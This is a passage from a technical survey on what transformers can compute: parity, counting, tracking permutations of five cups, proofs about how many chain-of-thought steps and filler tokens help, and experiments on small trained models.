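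The hand-built model shows how this can happen. If training produced this model but with the weight that computes k/n 0.2% too high, the model would compute a count of 5.01 for a list with 5 ones out of 10, which is close enough to 5. For 500 ones out of 1,000, it would compute 501, mark the wrong column and answer "odd". The same error barely affects the majority task, where it changes 0.516 to 0.517. A model can therefore do parity perfectly at the lengths it was trained on and fail on longer lists, even if its method would work at every length with slightly better weights.

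Training also gets harder. Gradient descent, the usual training method, improves the weights in small steps, and it works badly when good settings are surrounded by bad ones. Hahn and Rofin trained small models on lists of 4 to 30 entries and found that the solutions for parity became more fragile as the lists got longer. The solutions for majority were far less fragile, and their fragility changed little with length. Dozens of their runs did learn parity at a fixed length of 25, so models can learn parity on short lists.

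In another experiment, they made up random yes-or-no rules for lists of 10 bits and trained models on 128 to 512 of the 1,024 possible lists. On the remaining lists, the models behaved as if the rule were less sensitive than it was. This suggests that where training data leave gaps, transformers tend to give answers that depend less on single bits than the true rule does.

The theorem needs no assumption about precision or hard attention, but it covers only models in which every column can read every other, so it may not apply to language models. It holds as the length goes to infinity and gives no specific length at which the difficulty begins. It also describes which solutions are fragile, not what gradient descent will do. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) shows why such gaps matter. It proves that a transformer with random weights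 almost surely fails at parity on long enough lists, but the same proof applies to the trivial task of reporting the first entry, which transformers learn reliably at moderate lengths.

The assumptions behind the results on parity differ enough to be worth setting side by side.

| Result | Attention | Precision and other assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hahn, hard attention | one column per head | any precision | cannot compute parity at every length |
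| Hahn, softmax | softmax | exact numbers, Lipschitz components | confidence falls to chance, accuracy may not |
| Chiang and Cholak | softmax, reading in both directions | exact numbers, position code i/n | two layers can compute parity |
| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | softmax, either kind of reading | exact numbers | one layer cannot compute parity, four can |
| Hahn and Rofin | softmax, reading in both directions | exact numbers, vectors much longer than the number of layers | solutions for parity are fragile on long lists |

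As the table above shows, softmax attention with a fixed number of bits cannot compute parity at every length. A model can avoid the fragility by writing the parity so far after each entry, because each new answer then depends only on the last answer and the next entry.

### Width and vocabulary

Exact counting gets harder as the number of different tokens grows. Yehudai and colleagues studied the task of reporting how often the last token of a text appears in it. If the model's vectors have at least as many entries as there are different tokens, each token can have its own entry. Uniform attention then computes each token's frequency, and one layer can output the correct count.

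If m is larger than d, some tokens share entries, and their counts interfere. With at least twice as many tokens as entries, this method is off by at least about $\sqrt{n}$ on some inputs. The model can instead attend only to copies of the token it is counting. If there are c copies, each gets a weight of about 1/c, and the feed-forward network has to turn 1/c back into c. This is hard for large c because the weights are so close together: 1/100 and 1/101 differ by only 0.0001. To do it accurately, the network needs a width proportional to n.

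Yehudai and colleagues also prove a bound for any number of layers, but it depends on how strongly the layers can amplify small differences. Models with large weights can easily avoid the bound, and amplification multiplies from layer to layer, so we can conclude little from it about models with dozens of layers.

Their experiments fit the theory better than one might expect from such loose bounds. Small transformers with vectors of 16 to 64 numbers counted well when the vocabulary was small and got steadily worse as it grew. Adding layers delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Models trained on texts of 50 tokens failed on anything longer.

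They also asked four language models from 2024, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, to answer immediately. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 got much worse on longer lists, while Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, whose training included more code, mathematics or synthetic data, did far better. They attribute the remaining errors to the architecture rather than to training, but the large differences between the models suggest that training matters a great deal.

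### How far current models can count

Current models count short lists well. *The Position Curse* (2026) tested Qwen3.5 on lists of up to 20 items. The model with 2 billion parameters was right 78% of the time, the one with 4 billion 96%, and the one with 9 billion 100%.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested 205 models on long rows of identical items, such as "a, a, a". For each model, they measured the longest row it could count exactly more than half the time. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89 and Claude Fable 5 reached 317. Accuracy stayed near 100% up to the limit and then collapsed within a narrow range of lengths. Across release years, the median limit grew only 1.6-fold, while the amount of text models can take in grew about 80-fold.

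Dai and Fan compared 77 models with chain-of-thought reasoning switched on and off. The median change was zero, although reasoning used 224 times as many tokens. They suggest this is because the items are identical. A note such as "40 so far" is of little use if nothing in the row shows where the fortieth item is.

Writing does help when the items differ. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) asked models to count 1 to 20 target items scattered through passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Without thinking, accuracy dropped sharply at larger counts, even in short passages. The models did better when they could think first, but still struggled with large counts in long passages.

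It can be hard to tell whether a model has answered without reasoning. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) tested counting in images and asked models for only the answer, but Gemini 3.7 Flash still used a median of 480 hidden reasoning tokens per answer. The Qwen models used none and could count only 6 or 7 objects with 80% accuracy.

The wrong answers show that accuracy in counting and accuracy in parity can diverge in either direction. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), Qwen models and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma often gave a nearby even number when the length was odd, so the count was almost right but the parity was wrong. Dai and Fan found the opposite in Gemini 3.7 Flash, which reasons before it answers. Of its 47 errors just past its limit, 32 were exactly 100 too low, which is a large counting error but leaves the parity correct.

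A model's internal vectors sometimes represent the count more accurately than its answer does. Dai and Fan trained simple readouts on the internal vectors of six open-weight models. Past the count at which the answers went wrong, the readout from an early layer still rose with the true count, though more slowly, while the readout from the last layer fell. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) likewise traces such errors to a failure to pass the count on to the output.

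### Cannot express, or does not learn

If TC0 ≠ NC1, transformers cannot express a procedure that tracks five cups over inputs of any length. Every model of a given depth and precision must therefore start to fail at some input length, whichever company trained it and however the input is written. Fixing this requires more depth, a different architecture or written steps.

When a transformer can express a task but has difficulty learning it, failures should depend much more on the details of training. Models of similar design should perform very differently, accuracy should fall once inputs are slightly longer than the longest training examples, and better data should help without any change to the architecture.

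The counting failures look more like a result of training than a limit set by depth. Dai and Fan tested 16 models with 11 ways of writing the list, and differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in how far they could count (on a logarithmic scale). The format of the list also mattered. One leading model counted to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. A limit on depth would not explain that difference, and neither would rounding, though rounding may contribute. A developer could therefore raise these limits with the next round of training, so even if a model miscounts 90 items today, its successor may be able to count them without writing out the count.

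## Proofs about what written steps add

A model can track five cups through a list of updates of any length if it writes down the running product, the single permutation that combines all the updates so far. The table below shows the running product for the five swaps in the opening shell game, with each swap written as a permutation of five objects.

| Next permutation | What it does | Running product the model writes | Order of the cups |
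|---|---|---|---|
| 32145 | swaps positions 1 and 3 | 32145 | C B A D E |
| 12543 | swaps positions 3 and 5 | 52143 | C B E D A |
| 14325 | swaps positions 2 and 4 | 54123 | C D E B A |
| 42315 | swaps positions 1 and 4 | 51423 | B D E C A |
| 12354 | swaps positions 4 and 5 | 41523 | B D E A C |

The third digit of each product gives the position of the ball, which starts in position 3 and moves through 1, 1, 1, 4 and 5. The model needs only the third product, 54123, and the fourth permutation, 42315, to write the fourth product. This takes one lookup in the 120-by-120 table of compositions, so the thousandth step takes no more work than the first.

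The model also has to find the right permutation in the list, using the same few layers at every length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, solve this with averages. The t-th permutation has t tokens before it, counting a marker at the start of the list. If its column averages over those tokens, and only the marker has the value 1, the result is 1/t. When the model is about to write the t-th product, it averages in the same way over the marker and the t − 1 products it has already written, and gets 1/t again. Each column then turns its fraction x into the vector (x, 1, −x, −1) and rescales it to length 1. The match between two such vectors is

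$$\frac{1 + xy}{\sqrt{(1+x^2)(1+y^2)}}$$

which equals 1 if x = y and is smaller otherwise, so attention can pick out the t-th permutation. The margin is tiny. At t = 1,000, the next permutation in the list scores only about 5 × 10⁻¹³ less than the right one. The proof therefore assumes averaging hard attention, which ignores everything except the best match.

### What a given number of steps can do

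Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how the computational power of a fixed-depth transformer grows with the number of tokens it writes before answering. Li, Liu and colleagues did the same independently in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024).

| Steps for an input of length n | If n = 1,000 | What the model can compute |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | nothing outside TC0 |
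| about log n | 10 | still nothing outside TC0 |
| about n | 1,000 | every tracking task with finitely many states, including S5 |
| about n² | 1,000,000 | also whether a network of one-way links has a route between two points |
| any polynomial in n | | exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time |

Logarithmically many steps add so little because they allow few possible chains. Suppose the model writes $c \log_2 n$ tokens, each of them 0 or 1. Only $n^c$ chains are possible, and a circuit can try all of them at once. For each chain, it uses one copy of the model per token to check that the model would write that token after the ones before it. Exactly one chain passes every check, and the circuit outputs the answer that follows it. All the copies run in parallel, so the depth stays constant. A larger vocabulary only raises the exponent. Merrill and Sabharwal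 had a weaker bound for this case, the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory. That class contains NC1, so their bound left open whether log n steps were enough for five cups. The argument by Li and colleagues implies that log n steps are not enough if TC0 ≠ NC1.

Log n written tokens are not enough to compose a list of n permutations, even though composing them in pairs takes only log n rounds. Ten written tokens give a model about ten times as many sequential layers. But the first round of pairing turns a thousand permutations into 500 results, all of which would have to get back to the lower layers for the next round, and a written token carries only a few bits back. Repeating a block of layers log n times is enough, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's work on logarithmic depth, because each repetition passes on every column's whole vector.

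With more steps, a model can imitate a general computer. In Li and colleagues' proof, the model computes one gate per token, so T tokens can simulate any circuit with T gates. The position code at each step contains the type of the next gate and the locations of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two values, the feed-forward network combines them, and the model writes the result. The depth of the circuit doesn't matter, because each written value enters again at the first layer. Merrill and Sabharwal simulate a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one change to the tape and one movement of the machine. The model adds up the past movements to find the machine's current position, then looks up what the machine last wrote there. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that, with no limit on the number of steps, even softmax attention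 with O(log n) bits can simulate any Turing machine.

Some of these gains do not depend on any conjecture. A model that stores numbers with a fixed number of bits is limited to AC0 in one pass, and AC0 provably excludes parity. Li and colleagues proved that such a model can compute parity and track five cups if it writes linearly many steps and its vectors grow in length like log n. If the model stores numbers with O(log n) bits, one pass can do more, and the claim that written steps help with five cups then depends on the conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1. In both cases the proofs use weights set by hand, so they do not show that training would find those weights.

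### How many steps are necessary

In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that a model cannot compute parity with far fewer written steps than there are entries. Like Hahn in his impossibility proof, they assume unique hard attention, in which each attention head reads exactly one column.

Although the model reads one column at a time, every entry can influence which column a head reads. A single head can therefore check whether a list contains a zero, since it can go straight to a zero if there is one. Reading one column at a time is thus not enough to show that parity needs many steps, and the proof has to rule out a similar shortcut.

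As in Hahn's proof, fixing some of the entries makes every number inside the network depend on at most c of the remaining entries, where c does not grow with n. If a model with L layers and H heads writes T tokens, fixing at most $cHLT$ more entries determines every token in the chain, and so the answer. When T is a small enough fraction of n, some entries are still free. Flipping one of them changes the parity but not the model's answer, so the model must be wrong on some list. T therefore has to grow at least in proportion to n. The constant of proportionality could be very small for a model with many layers and heads, so the bound does not give a useful number of steps for a particular model.

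The same method shows that any task with finitely many states either is in AC0 and needs no chain, or needs a chain that grows in proportion to the input. It therefore proves that tracking five cups requires a linear chain under unique hard attention, without assuming TC0 ≠ NC1. Amiri and colleagues found similar bounds for other problems. For example, a model needs at least about n steps to compute the middle digit of the product of two n-digit binary numbers. About n log n steps are enough for the whole product, compared with about n² for the method taught in school.

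The bounds apply to the hardest inputs of each length, and an average input might need fewer steps. They also do not hold for softmax attention in general, since Chiang and Cholak's two-layer model computes parity with no written steps, given exact arithmetic. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether some other kind of attention allows much shorter chains that a model can learn in practice. In their training runs on lists of up to 500 entries, models could skip some running parities but had to write at least about every third one.

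For five cups and attention that can average, the known lower and upper bounds on the number of steps needed are far apart. A model can do the task in n steps, and if TC0 ≠ NC1, no fixed multiple of log n steps is enough. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) conjecture that a reliable model needs at least about n/log n steps for $A_5$. This can be true only if the model's vectors do not grow too fast with the input. There are $60^{\log_2 n} \approx n^{5.9}$ lists of $\log_2 n$ permutations from $A_5$, few enough for a lookup table of polynomial size. A model with polynomially long vectors could use such tables to compose $\log_2 n$ blocks of $\log_2 n$ permutations in parallel, then use one more table to compose the results, which would cover $(\log_2 n)^2$ permutations per written token. A list of a million permutations would then take about 2,500 steps, compared with the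 conjectured minimum of about 50,000.

### Filler adds width but not depth

Researchers have also asked whether a model benefits from extra tokens that contain no information, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer. Each dot adds a column of vectors that the model can use for calculations. But the dots are known in advance, so the model processes them all in the same pass as the question, and no intermediate result gets back to the first layer.

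Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, point out that adding dots keeps the model inside TC0. If the number of dots is polynomial in n, the input length is too, so the circuit's size remains polynomial in n and its depth does not change. So if TC0 ≠ NC1, no polynomial number of dots lets a fixed-depth model track five cups at every length.

Dots can help with work that splits into independent parts. Pfau and his co-authors used the 3SUM task, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In their version, the numbers are added digit by digit without carrying, so 12, 45 and 53 give 00. A list of 100 numbers contains 161,700 triples but only 4,950 pairs. At each dot, the model can add one pair in one layer and look for a third number that completes the sum in the next. The last column then checks whether a third number was found at any dot. A small four-layer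 transformer learned the task with perfect accuracy, and did much worse without the dots. A reader who saw only the dots would learn nothing about the sums.

The same experiments show that using dots is hard to learn. The models learned to do it when their training data also included chains that listed the sums of all the pairs. They did not learn it from chains in which later steps depended on earlier results, which is how people usually reason on paper.

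Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that transformers with polynomially many filler tokens can compute everything in TC0, assuming averaging hard attention and O(log n) bits of precision. The proof uses $n^k$ filler tokens, one for each way of choosing k positions in the input. Each column evaluates a statement about its choice of positions, and attention counts how many choices make it true. Earlier proofs needed vectors whose length grows polynomially with the input to reach all of TC0. With filler tokens, the vectors can have a fixed length, as they do in real models. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) examines how far such results depend on design details and identifies numerical precision and depth as the ones that matter most.

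Amiri and colleagues proved that under unique hard attention, a chain of dots would have to be longer than any polynomial in n even to compute parity, whereas a chain of running parities needs only n tokens.

Language models from 2023, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks, but some later models benefit from it. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) gave models sums whose two terms were facts they had to recall. Fifty dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and fifty counting tokens raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler placed before the question did not help. This fits the architecture, because columns can read only from earlier columns, so those before the question cannot work on it.

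### The ceiling of a task

The results so far concern what some transformer could do with a suitable chain. He et al. ask how much a given model, regardless of its training, can still do without the content of its chain. They call a circuit shallow if it has constant depth, polynomial size and TC0 gates, and define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it.

In symbols, let y(x) be the right answer for input x, and let $\mathcal{C}_n(d,s)$ be the set of circuits for inputs of length n that have depth at most d and size at most $n^s$. The circuits may use a string r of random bits. The ceiling is

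$$\text{shallow}_n(d,s) = \sup_{C \in \mathcal{C}_n(d,s)} \Pr_{x,r}\left[C(x,r) = y(x)\right]$$

where x follows whatever distribution of inputs belongs to the task. It is important to fix d and s before looking for the best circuit. Otherwise, one could choose a large enough lookup table at every n, and every ceiling would be 1.

The ceiling also limits procedures that run the model a fixed number of times. Running a transformer five times, feeding each output into the next run, amounts to stacking five shallow circuits. The stack is deeper than a single circuit, but its depth still does not grow with the input, so the procedure can compute no more than a circuit of that larger depth and size can. The same is true if the model passes hidden vectors between runs instead of tokens.

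He and colleagues distinguish three degrees of seriality, each stronger than the one before. Here b is the accuracy of guessing.

| Degree | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently serial | no family of shallow circuits is right on every input | $A_5$, when nearly all lists contain at most three permutations that move anything |
| Average-case serial | there is an ε > 0 such that, for every d and s, the ceiling is at most 1 − ε for all large enough n | $S_5$ with random lists: ceiling 1/60, guessing 1/120 |
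| Maximally serial | for every d, s and k, the ceiling is at most $b + n^{-k}$ for all large enough n | $A_5$ with random lists: ceiling and guessing both 1/60 |

The first example shows why the distribution of inputs matters. A shallow circuit can find the three permutations that move something and compose them, so it fails only on rare lists. A model without a chain could do as well. For random lists from $S_5$, a shallow circuit can tell whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, which rules out half of the 120 possible answers and doubles the accuracy of a guess. In $A_5$ every permutation is even, so knowing this doesn't help. With four cups the accuracy ceiling is 1, because $S_4$ is soluble.

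The ceiling for $A_5$ strengthens the earlier conclusion that no shallow circuit can get 60% of random lists right. Majority voting cannot prove this stronger bound, because a circuit that is right 3% of the time might give some wrong answer more often than the right one. Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola proved the underlying result in 2013, and He and colleagues give another proof. They randomise both ends of the list so that, once the randomisation is undone, the circuit makes the same pattern of errors on every list. A larger circuit can store this pattern in advance. It runs the small circuit on many randomised versions of a hard list and checks which of the 60 possible answers best fits the outputs. In $A_5$, two answers can fit equally well only if the small circuit's outputs are spread evenly over all 60 permutations, in which case its accuracy is 1/60. Any small circuit that is noticeably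 better than guessing could therefore be used to build a shallow circuit that is right on every list.

### Necessity, Depth and Locality

He and colleagues prove three theorems about the chain a trained model writes. Suppose a model tracks random lists from $A_5$ with 99% accuracy when it writes a chain.

*Necessity* concerns what happens if someone replaces the finished chain without regard to its content, for example with dots, random words or a copy of the question, and then has the model answer in one pass. The accuracy falls to the ceiling or below:

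$$\text{succ}_n(\pi^{\Phi}) \le \text{shallow}_n(d,s)$$

Here π is the model, Φ is the replacement and succ is accuracy. In the example, accuracy on long enough lists drops from 99% to about 1.7%. The proof starts from the fact that the replacement does not depend on the original chain. The model may have run thousands of times to write that chain, but those runs have no effect on the answer. Only the procedure that produced the replacement and one pass of the model contribute to it, and together they form a shallow circuit. The procedure must itself be shallow, so the theorem would not apply if a person worked out the right running products and pasted them in.

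*Depth* is about whether a shallow procedure could have written the chain in the first place. Let φ be a shallow procedure that tries to imitate the model's chains. Its imitation error $\eta_n$ is the average total variation distance between its chains and the model's. This distance is 0 if the two produce every chain with equal probability and 1 if they have no chain in common. The theorem states that

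$$\text{succ}_n(\pi) - \text{shallow}_n(d,s) \le \eta_n$$

In the example, the imitation error $\eta_n$ must be at least about 0.97, because replacing the model's chain with the imitation changes the accuracy by at most $\eta_n$, and by Necessity the new accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling.

A shallow procedure can write any chain of fixed length by running the model once per token. A chain that lifts accuracy above the ceiling must therefore get longer as the input grows, and its tokens must build on one another over more rounds. The chain can still contain a lot of padding. If a shallow procedure can reconstruct part of the chain from the rest, the theorem also holds for the rest alone. Developers can train a model to leave out this padding, but they cannot compress the chain for a serial task into a fixed number of tokens without losing accuracy.

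*Locality* concerns the last pass, which reads the input and the finished chain and produces the answer. Since this pass is a shallow circuit too,

$$\text{succ}_n(\pi) \le \text{dec}_n(\pi; d, s)$$

where dec is the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach when it sees both the input and the chain. By the time the model stops writing, one more shallow computation is enough to get the answer. For running products this is trivial, because the last token is the answer. Checking the chain is easy as well. A shallow circuit can compare each product with the one before it and the next permutation, all in parallel, even though it could not have written the chain.

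Locality also limits what one can learn from experiments that damage a chain instead of replacing it. If a model stays accurate after its chain is shuffled, the answer must still be readable from the shuffled text, but it may also be readable when accuracy drops. He and colleagues construct two models that write identical chains and are always right. Shuffling leaves the first model's accuracy at 100% and reduces the second's almost to chance, because the second ignores any chain that is out of order. Replacing the chain without reading it gives clearer evidence, and He and colleagues mainly used this intervention in their experiments on trained models.

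### Where the theorems stop

The Necessity, Depth and Locality theorems hold whether or not TC0 equals NC1, but the ceilings of 1/60 for $A_5$ and $S_5$ depend on the two classes being different. If the classes were equal, both ceilings would be 1, and the theorems would still be true but would put no limit on a model without its chain. He and colleagues assume slightly more than that the classes differ. They assume that every family of shallow circuits fails at all large enough lengths. The usual conjecture implies failure only at infinitely many lengths, and the ceilings then hold at infinitely many lengths too. An unconditional version for models with a fixed number of bits replaces TC0 with AC0 and $A_5$ with parity. Its ceiling approaches 1/2, the accuracy of random guessing.

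The list length at which the ceiling takes effect depends on d and s, and therefore on the model. A model with more layers can handle longer lists before its accuracy has to fall, but the proofs do not give a length for any particular model. Filler also changes this length, because it increases the size of the circuit. The theorems are therefore consistent with dots helping at every length people use in practice, even on a maximally serial task.

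None of the three theorems requires the chain to be faithful, meaning that it gives the real reasons for the answer, or readable by anyone except the model. If a serial task requires a chain, the chain's content matters, but it can be in any code that the last pass can decode. A model could name each of the 60 permutations in $A_5$ after a different flower and write the running products as a list of flowers. Its accuracy would depend on that list as much as on the same products written in digits.

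## Small transformers trained to track state

The proofs don't give the list length at which a particular model starts to fail. Researchers have looked for that length by training small transformers from scratch. They know the task's ceiling, so they can compare each measured accuracy with an exact prediction. They also choose all the training data and can vary the number of layers without changing anything else. But an eight-layer model trained only on permutations is weak evidence about a model thousands of times larger trained on much of the internet. And when a small model fails, the cause may be its depth or its training.

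### Shortcuts

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) were among the first to study what shallow transformers learn when trained to track state. They defined a shortcut as a method whose depth grows more slowly than the number of updates, such as composing permutations in pairs instead of using one layer per update. They focused on shortcuts whose width grows at most polynomially, which excludes giant lookup tables.

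Some shortcuts need only two layers. One tracks the position of someone walking left and right along a corridor, where a step into a wall has no effect. It works for corridors of any length and any number of steps, provided the layers are wide enough. The model finds the last time the walker was at a wall and counts the left and right steps since then.

In their experiments, shallow transformers learned shortcuts for a wide variety of tasks with ordinary training. This result was not certain in advance, because the theorem that guarantees many of these shortcuts exist doesn't provide a way to find them. But the learned shortcuts worked poorly on lists of unfamiliar lengths, and transformers did worse than recurrent networks when fewer intermediate states were used as training targets. Training the models to write down each state and to attend mainly to recent tokens reduced both problems.

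### Five cups with and without a chain

He and colleagues trained transformers with two, four or eight layers on random lists of permutations from $A_5$, with one token per permutation. Each model saw between 1.5 and 4 million lists, and each test used 10,000 new ones.

Models that learned to write the running products were right every time, at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188. Guessing would score 1/60 on average, or about 0.0167, and that score typically varies by about 0.0013 on 10,000 lists, so these models did no better than guessing.

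The Necessity theorem predicts this drop for $A_5$, but the drop alone does not show that the task requires a chain. Accuracy also dropped for a counter that wraps round at 60, which one pass can track, and for parity. Models trained to write running parities fell to about 50% without them, although 15 of 18 models trained without a chain reached at least 99.7%. A model that has learned to read the answer off the end of its chain has not been trained to work it out any other way.

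Reinforcement learning did not change the result. He and colleagues stopped the supervised training of a four-layer model early, while it still made many mistakes on lists of 32, and then rewarded it only for correct final answers. After training with three different reinforcement learning methods, accuracy was between 71% and 80% with the chain and between 1.4% and 1.9% without it. They had first tried this with a model that was already perfect, but it learned nothing because every answer earned the same reward. Because the models had already learned to write running products, the experiment does not show what kind of chain would emerge from reinforcement learning alone.

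Models trained without a chain are more informative about depth. He and colleagues trained these models on the correct running product at every position in the list, which is the strongest supervision available without a chain. They measured the tracked prefix, the longest opening stretch of the list in which the model's running product is right at least 90% of the time at each position.

| Layers | Accuracy on whole lists | Tracked prefix | If each layer handled one permutation | If each layer doubled the stretch covered |
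|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | collapses at length 16 | about 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | collapses at length 64 | about 30 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | still 0.886 at length 64 | about 110 | 8 | 256 |

With two or four layers, the number of permutations a model tracked from the start of the list hardly depended on the list's length. A four-layer model followed about the first 30 permutations and then lost track, however many came after them.

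The last two columns of the table show what two simple methods would achieve. All the models did much better than one permutation per layer, so they must have learned some shortcut. The two-layer and four-layer models also beat pairing, which is possible because a layer can combine more than two permutations at once. But the gain from extra depth was smaller than pairing would allow. Each doubling of the depth multiplied the length of the tracked prefix by a little less than four, so the length grew roughly with the square of the depth. If it had grown exponentially, every two added layers would have multiplied it by the same factor, and eight layers would have covered about 420 permutations.

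Three depths are too few to establish a law, and the eight-layer figure is the least certain. The comparison used lists of at most 128 permutations, so the eight-layer model's tracked prefix of 110 is close to the maximum. That figure is also hard to reconcile with an accuracy of only 0.886 at length 64, perhaps because training runs differ. Longer lists could not resolve the uncertainty, because at length 256 the training budget was too small even for simple counters. Extending the square law to 60 layers would give a tracked prefix of about 6,000, but 60 layers is far outside the range of the data, and ordinary text rarely states the result after every update.

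### Chains that skip steps

Next, He and colleagues trained four-layer models to write only some of the running products, such as every second or every fourth one. These models never did better than guessing. Only models that wrote every product solved the task.

The proofs do not explain this failure. He and colleagues take it as evidence that a chain helps only if its length grows with the input, but a chain with every second product does grow with the input. For each token, the model has to compose the last product with two new permutations, and four layers can compose about 30.

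The more likely cause is a lack of intermediate targets. A model that writes every product has to learn a table with 60 × 60 = 3,600 entries. A model that writes every second product has to learn the combined effect of three permutations, which has 60 × 60 × 60 = 216,000 cases, and it is never trained on the intermediate product.

Other experiments by He and colleagues point the same way. When the final answer was the only target, models without a chain learned nothing about $A_5$ at any length. They also failed to learn the counter that wraps round at 60, even with lists of eight, although models with a target at every position learned it. With lists from $S_5$, a model trained only on the final answer did not learn whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, even after 120,000 training steps. With a target at every position, most models learned this at lengths from 16 to 128. These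 targets may help so much because the early positions in a list pose short, easy versions of the task.

Earlier attempts to train transformers on parity may have failed for the same reason. Some of the difficulty attributed to the architecture may come from training a model on only the final result of a long computation.

### A solvable task that training does not solve

The result that fits the theory least well concerns the group $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$. Tracking it means following four cups through rearrangements that each take an even number of swaps, while keeping a counter that wraps round at five. The 12 possible rearrangements and five counter values give 60 states, the same number as in $A_5$. But this group is soluble, so its ceiling is 1. If the difference between TC0 and NC1 explained the results, models without a chain should do far better on this group than on $A_5$.

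At length 128, the four-layer models scored 25%. He and colleagues looked at the errors and found that the models had learned everything that counting alone can give. Four cups can be divided into two pairs in three ways:

- 1 with 2, and 3 with 4
- 1 with 3, and 2 with 4
- 1 with 4, and 2 with 3

Any even rearrangement of the cups either leaves these three pairings in place or moves them round in a cycle. A counter that wraps round at three can track that cycle, and the order of the updates does not matter. Together, this counter and the one that wraps round at five narrow the 60 possible answers to four. The models identified the right group of four at least 99.9% of the time (averaged over positions from 16 onwards) and then guessed among the four, so they were right on a quarter of the lists.

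To pick the right one of the four, a model has to combine each update with the first counter's value at that moment, and no model learned to do this in any of the training runs.

Merrill and colleagues had found something similar in 2024. They trained transformers of different depths with a target at every position and recorded how many layers were needed to exceed 90% accuracy at each list length. The number of layers rose with length for $A_5$, as expected, but also for $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$. A single-layer recurrent network learned both. Merrill and colleagues suggested that transformers might be unable to express the shallow solution, or might be able to express it but have difficulty learning it.

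The theory now favours the second explanation, though not conclusively for models this small, because a constant number of layers can still be large. The construction for idealised attention described earlier uses eight layers per counter, so it would need 32 layers for this group, which breaks down into four counters. However, Liu and colleagues showed that a single layer can implement a counter if its feed-forward network can widen as the list gets longer. With their method, a few layers should be enough for lists of 128.

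The results on $A_5$ are therefore consistent with a limit on what shallow circuits can compute, but they are not good evidence for one. They match the predicted ceiling, but a four-layer model also fails on a task whose ceiling is 1, and for both groups the accuracy at length 128 is what counting and guessing would give. The experiments show more directly that training a fixed-depth model tends to produce methods that stop working after some number of updates, whether or not a better method exists.

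### Two mechanisms for composing permutations

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li and colleagues examined how trained models compose permutations. They generated a million lists of 100 permutations of three or five objects and trained Pythia and GPT-2 models, most of them pretrained on ordinary text, to give the running product at every position. Nearly all of the models learned one of two mechanisms, across different sizes and starting points.

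The first, called the associative algorithm, is the pairing method described earlier, in which the blocks of composed permutations double in length each round. Here every column builds up its own block, not just every second one. If $h_{t,r}$ is what column $t$ holds after round $r$, then

$$h_{t,r} = h_{t-2^{r-1},\,r-1}\; h_{t,r-1}$$

with the earlier block on the left. Seven rounds therefore produce all 100 running products.

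In the second mechanism, called the parity-associative algorithm, the early layers count the odd permutations (those made of an odd number of swaps), using some attention heads that attend mostly to them. The model uses this count to compute whether the running product is even or odd, which rules out half of the possible answers. The later layers find the right answer among the rest by combining blocks as before.

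Li and colleagues used several kinds of evidence to tell the two apart.

**Patching.** They changed the first permutation in a list, which changes the final answer, and ran the model on the new list. At one layer, they then replaced the vectors in the first few columns with those from the original run. If the model returned to the original answer, the last column must still have depended on those columns. In models with the associative algorithm, the number of columns they had to replace roughly doubled from layer to layer, as expected if each round doubles the block length. Models with the other mechanism showed the same pattern when the two lists had the same parity. When the parities differed, replacing some of the columns after the early layers could restore the rest of the answer but not its parity, because the last column had already collected the parity information.

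**Probing.** They trained simple readouts to predict the answer from the vectors at each layer. In both kinds of model, the share of positions where the readouts were correct grew roughly exponentially with depth. Readouts could predict the parity alone from the early layers in the second kind of model, but only from the last layer or not at all in the first kind.

They measured how often each attention head attended significantly more to odd permutations than to even ones. In models with the second mechanism, the best heads did so at 80% to 90% of the list lengths tested. In models with the first mechanism, no head did so at more than about 6% of lengths. Attention in those models instead formed overlapping trees that reached further back at each layer.

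These tests could have ruled out the two mechanisms, but they cannot prove that a model works exactly as described. The second stage of the parity-associative algorithm is especially unclear. Models from different training runs represented the remaining information differently, and Li and colleagues suspect that this stage relies partly on heuristics or memorisation.

They found no model that composed the permutations one at a time, and none that used a fully parallel method. The lack of a parallel method is notable because the permutations of three objects form a soluble group, so a constant number of layers could have handled lists of any length. As with $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$, the models learned the part of the shallow solution that needs only counting, and for the rest they used a method that works only up to a limited length.

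The mechanisms lead to different errors on long lists. A model with the associative algorithm starts getting the parity wrong at the same list length as the whole answer. A model with the parity-associative algorithm keeps getting the parity right for longer, so its first wrong answers still have the right parity. The associative models also generalised to longer lists more often and tended to learn faster.

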